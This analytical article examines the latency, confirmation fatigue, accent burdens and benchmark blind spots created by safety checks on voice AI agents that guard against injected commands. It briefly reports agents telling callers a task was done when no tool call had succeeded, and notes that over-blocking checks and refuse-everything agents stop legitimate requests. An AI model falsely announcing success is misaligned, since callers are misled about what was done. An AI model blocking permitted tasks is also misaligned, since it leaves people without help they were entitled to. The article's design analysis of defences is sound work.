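Among the leading agents on the leaderboard in November 2026, xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 started speaking 0.81 seconds after a question ended, Gemini 3.8 Live took 1.18 seconds, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-Live took 1.24 and 1.34 seconds. These delays are already three to six times the average gap between human speakers.

A check on actions matters most in turns with a tool call, which can take much longer than other turns. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) tested 12 voice agents in simulated calls to an airline, a healthcare employer's HR department and an IT help desk. The three most accurate cascaded systems averaged more than 5 seconds in turns with a tool call. Two others took less than 2.7 seconds but made more mistakes.

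A judge that takes half a second would add about 10% to the longer delay and 19% to the shorter one. The added wait still matters in the slower systems, because their callers have already waited a long time.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) reports shorter delays of 0.90 to 1.15 seconds for agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI. But these figures average the time an agent takes to answer with the time it takes to stop talking when interrupted. The simulated tools also respond instantly, which a real bank's or calendar's tools wouldn't.

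### What each check adds

The time a judge adds depends on the model and on how much it reasons. In August 2026, LiveKit, a company that sells software for voice agents, published response times for language models playing a hotel receptionist. The times ranged from about 0.14 to 1.8 seconds, depending on the model and the measure. This is a vendor's test of a different task, so it gives only a rough idea of how long one extra call to a judge might take.

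The Artificial Analysis leaderboard times some models at both a low and a high reasoning setting. The differences are another rough guide to how much longer a user might wait if an agent reasoned more before acting.

| Model | Delay with minimal reasoning | Delay with high reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 1.12 s | 1.14 s | 0.02 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 0.97 s | 1.21 s | 0.24 s |
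| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0.96 s | 2.99 s | 2.03 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | 0.85 s | 4.28 s | 3.43 s |

The problems in this test are logic puzzles, which should usually take more thought than deciding whether a summary requires an email. Still, the results vary enough that a developer should time the specific judge they use.

Some of this time need not become silence, because a voice check or a second recogniser can start while the user is still speaking. If the main recogniser finishes 0.3 seconds after the user stops and the second finishes 0.5 seconds after, running them in parallel adds at most 0.2 seconds. It may add nothing, because the language model can start work from the first transcript, and the application needs the second only before the tool runs.

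The judge has to wait longer to start, since it can't check the arguments of a tool call until the model has written them. But the agent can talk while the judge works. If the judge takes *J* seconds and the agent speaks for *F* seconds in the meantime, the extra silence is

max(0, J − F)

If the judge takes 0.7 seconds, a short "let me see" would cover the whole check. If it occasionally takes 3 seconds, the user would hear about 2 seconds of silence after the phrase. Longer tasks are more likely to include a slow check. If 1 check in 20 is slow and a task needs five tool calls, the chance of at least one slow check is about 23%, assuming the delays are independent. This is why the designers of the medical agent focus on the slowest 1 to 5% of responses as well as the typical ones.

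The agent must not announce a result while a check is running. Ray and colleagues describe an agent that told a caller it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't called any tool. Artificial Analysis also found conversations in which the agent sounded as if it had finished the job although the necessary tool call had failed. A check that blocks an email would create the same problem if the agent had already said "I've sent it." The application should let the agent report success only after the tool has reported it.

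Any check meant to prevent a high-consequence action must finish before the tool runs. A lookup that only reads the user's data can start earlier, as long as the application doesn't release the result until the checks finish.

Spoken confirmation is much slower because it takes up a turn of the conversation. The question "Shall I email your calendar to an address that isn't in your contacts?" has 13 words and lasts about 5 seconds at 150 words a minute. The whole exchange takes about 8 seconds, including a second for the agent to begin, a quarter of a second before the user answers, half a second for "no" and another second for the agent to respond.

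The table puts these estimates together. None of the waits comes from a test of the complete check.

| Check | Earliest start | Likely extra wait |
|---|---|---|
| Voice check or second transcript | While the user is speaking | Little or none |
| Judge | When the tool call is complete | From a fraction of a second to several seconds, partly covered by speech |
| Fixed rule in code | When the tool call is complete | Too short to notice |
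| Spoken confirmation | When the tool call is complete | About 8 seconds |
| Button on a phone | When the tool call is complete | Depends on where the phone is |

### How many questions a person can answer properly

Suppose a user gives an agent 30 commands a day, and the application asks for confirmation whenever a judge like Voxtral-Mini flags one. At a false alarm rate of 4%, the user would get about 1.2 needless questions a day. If 1 command in 10,000 is injected and the judge catches 28% of injected commands, the user would get a justified question only about once every three years, after correctly answering "yes" to more than 1,400 needless ones.

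People respond less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence, a tendency called habituation. Asking 1,400 harmless questions in a row is very likely to cause it. The rule for when to ask treats the chance that a user wrongly approves an action as fixed, but that chance probably rises with the number of questions, so an application that asks too often makes each question less useful.

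If constant questions make users approve more injected payments, the best policy can change. When 1 payment in 1,000 was injected, always asking cost $1,500 per 10,000 payments and asking only about flagged ones cost $3,900, assuming users wrongly approve a fifth of the injected payments they are asked about. If constant questions raised that share to 90%, always asking would cost $5,000, the same as never asking. Asking only about flagged payments would become cheaper than always asking once constant questions raised the share above 68%, provided it stayed at a fifth for users who were asked less often.

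To measure that share, a researcher would have to present some unwanted actions to people who have used the agent for weeks. The simulated callers in *τ-Voice* and *EVA-Bench* can't replace these people because they pursue their assigned goals however often the agent asks. Artificial Analysis used real people, but they were paid to complete short tasks and had none of their own money at stake.

Findings about on-screen warnings wouldn't establish how carefully users respond to spoken checks. A dialog box stays visible until the user deals with it, while a spoken question is gone as soon as the agent has asked it. Users might therefore listen more closely, or they might say "yes" just to get on with the conversation.

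For now, the safest way to save the user's attention is to ask about fewer kinds of action. If only 1 of the 30 daily commands is serious, such as a payment or an email to a new address, and the application asks only about serious commands that the judge flags, needless questions fall from 1.2 a day to about one every 25 days. The user could reasonably treat such a rare question as a sign that something was wrong. However, commands with minor consequences, including some injected ones, would run without a question.

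### When the answer has to be exact

Some confirmations require more than a yes. The user may have to give a PIN, spell a name or repeat a random word, and the agent then has to recognise the response correctly.

In the *τ-Voice* tests, proving the caller's identity was the most common obstacle. The researchers told the agents to have callers spell names, email addresses and account numbers letter by letter, and to ask again if the check failed. The agents still got many wrong, and the caller could then do nothing else. The simulated callers were all legitimate, so the check was blocking people it should have let in. In noisier calls, some agents stopped responding after several failed attempts.

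Bogavelli and colleagues found a similar pattern among their seven cascaded systems. Those that transcribed names, codes and dates more accurately also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. Systems that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others. With so few systems, other differences between them could explain part of the gap, but a wrong account number can clearly make a call fail.

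Agents also make mistakes when they read details back. *EVA-Bench* measures how faithfully an agent's voice reproduces what it should say, and average scores ranged from 0.913 to 0.996 out of 1. Most errors were in codes made of letters and numbers. A caller can't tell from context that one character in a confirmation code is wrong, so they might approve the wrong booking or reject the right one. A screen is better for such details. If the user has no screen, the application could ask about something easier to recognise, such as a contact's name and the day of an appointment.

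### Who is asked more often

Accents provide the best measured example of an unequal burden, although the measurements are of task completion, not the checks. When Bogavelli and colleagues gave the same simulated callers a French accent, cascaded systems completed 10 percentage points fewer tasks on average, and the worst lost 17 points. None of the three audio-language models they tested lost significant accuracy.

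Ray and colleagues got a less reassuring result for such models. When they replaced American voices with a range of accents in a set of retail tasks, xAI's completion rate fell from 48% to 30% and OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, while Google's fell only from 45% to 44%.

OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 took part in both studies, so the model alone can't explain the difference. One study used only a French accent, while the other used several. Bogavelli and colleagues also note that *τ-Voice* changed the callers' personalities along with their accents, so some of the loss may come from what the callers said or how patient they were. Both teams used synthetic voices. The results justify testing each product on recordings of real speakers, but they don't support a general claim that audio-language models treat accents fairly or unfairly.

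A check could add to this burden. If a recogniser often gets someone's contacts wrong, the judge will flag more mismatches between the request and the tool call, and the user will have to answer more questions. Suppose two people each give 30 commands a day, and such errors occur in 5% of one person's commands and 15% of the other's. The first would get 1.5 extra questions a day and the second 4.5. The second person would also have more trouble with a spoken code and would be more likely to get used to approving questions without thinking. This follows from how the checks work, and a developer could test it by comparing false alarm rates between groups of speakers.

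People who share a room would have to answer more questions, because the voice-separation check from Liu and colleagues raises far more false alarms when several people are talking. Some agents also respond to coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks meant for other people. In *τ-Voice*, Google's agent correctly ignored these 54% of the time, xAI's 57% and OpenAI's only 6%.

Newer agents score above 90% on a different test that Artificial Analysis uses. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the test covers pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and short acknowledgements such as "yeah". It doesn't include remarks to someone else in the room, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can handle them.

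For drivers and people who can't use a screen, the cost depends mainly on the form of confirmation the developer chose. A button on a phone gives a blind user little protection unless the phone's own accessibility software reads the stored action aloud. Someone who can't press the button needs another independent channel, such as a switch they already use to control the phone. A driver can answer a spoken question, but doing so takes some attention off the road. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 220 metres during an 8-second exchange, which is a reason to postpone any action that can wait. Researchers would need to test the distraction itself in a driving simulator.

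### What the benchmarks count

A check also inconveniences the user when it stops a legitimate task, and this matters more as agents improve. In March 2026, Ray and colleagues reported that voice agents completed 31 to 51% of their customer-service tasks in clear conditions and 26 to 38% with realistic noise, accents and interruptions. A text agent using GPT-5 completed 85%.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Sierra, which developed the benchmark, reports in *𝜏-voice* that the best score went from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, released in April 2026. But *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that Artificial Analysis measured only 52.1% for the same model, so scores evidently depend heavily on how the test is run.

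The November leaderboard lists a top score of 82.8%, for Phonic 1.1. Its charts are labeled version 2.0 of the benchmark, which Artificial Analysis says can't be compared with version 1.0. Yet two older models have exactly the same scores as in May, so the summary table may mix the versions. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Success rates were higher in the live calls, which involved simpler tasks. Grok Voice 3.0 made the right final tool calls in 94.8% of these calls. The most preferred agent in August did so in only 74.6%, which suggested that people might be choosing pleasant conversation over correct results. By November, Gemini 3.8 Live was near the top of the preference ratings and succeeded 93.2% of the time, so users don't necessarily have to choose between the two.

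Suppose a check wrongly blocks 4% of tasks and the user gives up on those. An agent with a 74.6% success rate would drop to 71.6%, and its failures would increase by about 12%. Grok Voice 3.0 would drop from 94.8% to 91.0%, and its failures would increase by 73%. False alarms would then be one of the main causes of failure in the better agent, though the same rate would be hardly noticeable in the weaker one.

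Current scores make it hard to see how much of the user's time and attention the checks take. *τ-Voice* would count a wrongly blocked request as a failed task, together with failures caused by misheard names and faulty reasoning. The main measures of conversation quality don't include needless confirmations. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* defines success as making every required final call correctly, with no unintended final actions. An agent that asked three unnecessary questions before booking the right appointment would therefore still succeed, although the participant might prefer the other agent.

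*EVA-Bench* comes closer to measuring needless questions. It penalises an agent that acts without a required confirmation, and separately scores whether the conversation moves forward without stalling or repetition. A needless question could lower the second score, but so could a forgotten detail, so the score wouldn't show how many questions were needless. Jain and colleagues include 736 harmful requests in *VoiceAgentBench* to test whether agents refuse them. An agent that refused everything would do well on that part, so a developer would need to read that result alongside the results for ordinary tasks.

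A fairly simple experiment could measure these effects separately. Sierra's simulator can replay the same noise, accents and interruptions, so a developer could run each task with the checks off and then on. Comparing the runs would show how many legitimate tasks the checks blocked, how many questions they added and how much longer the caller waited. Repeating the test for each accent would show whether the checks burdened callers with some accents more than others.
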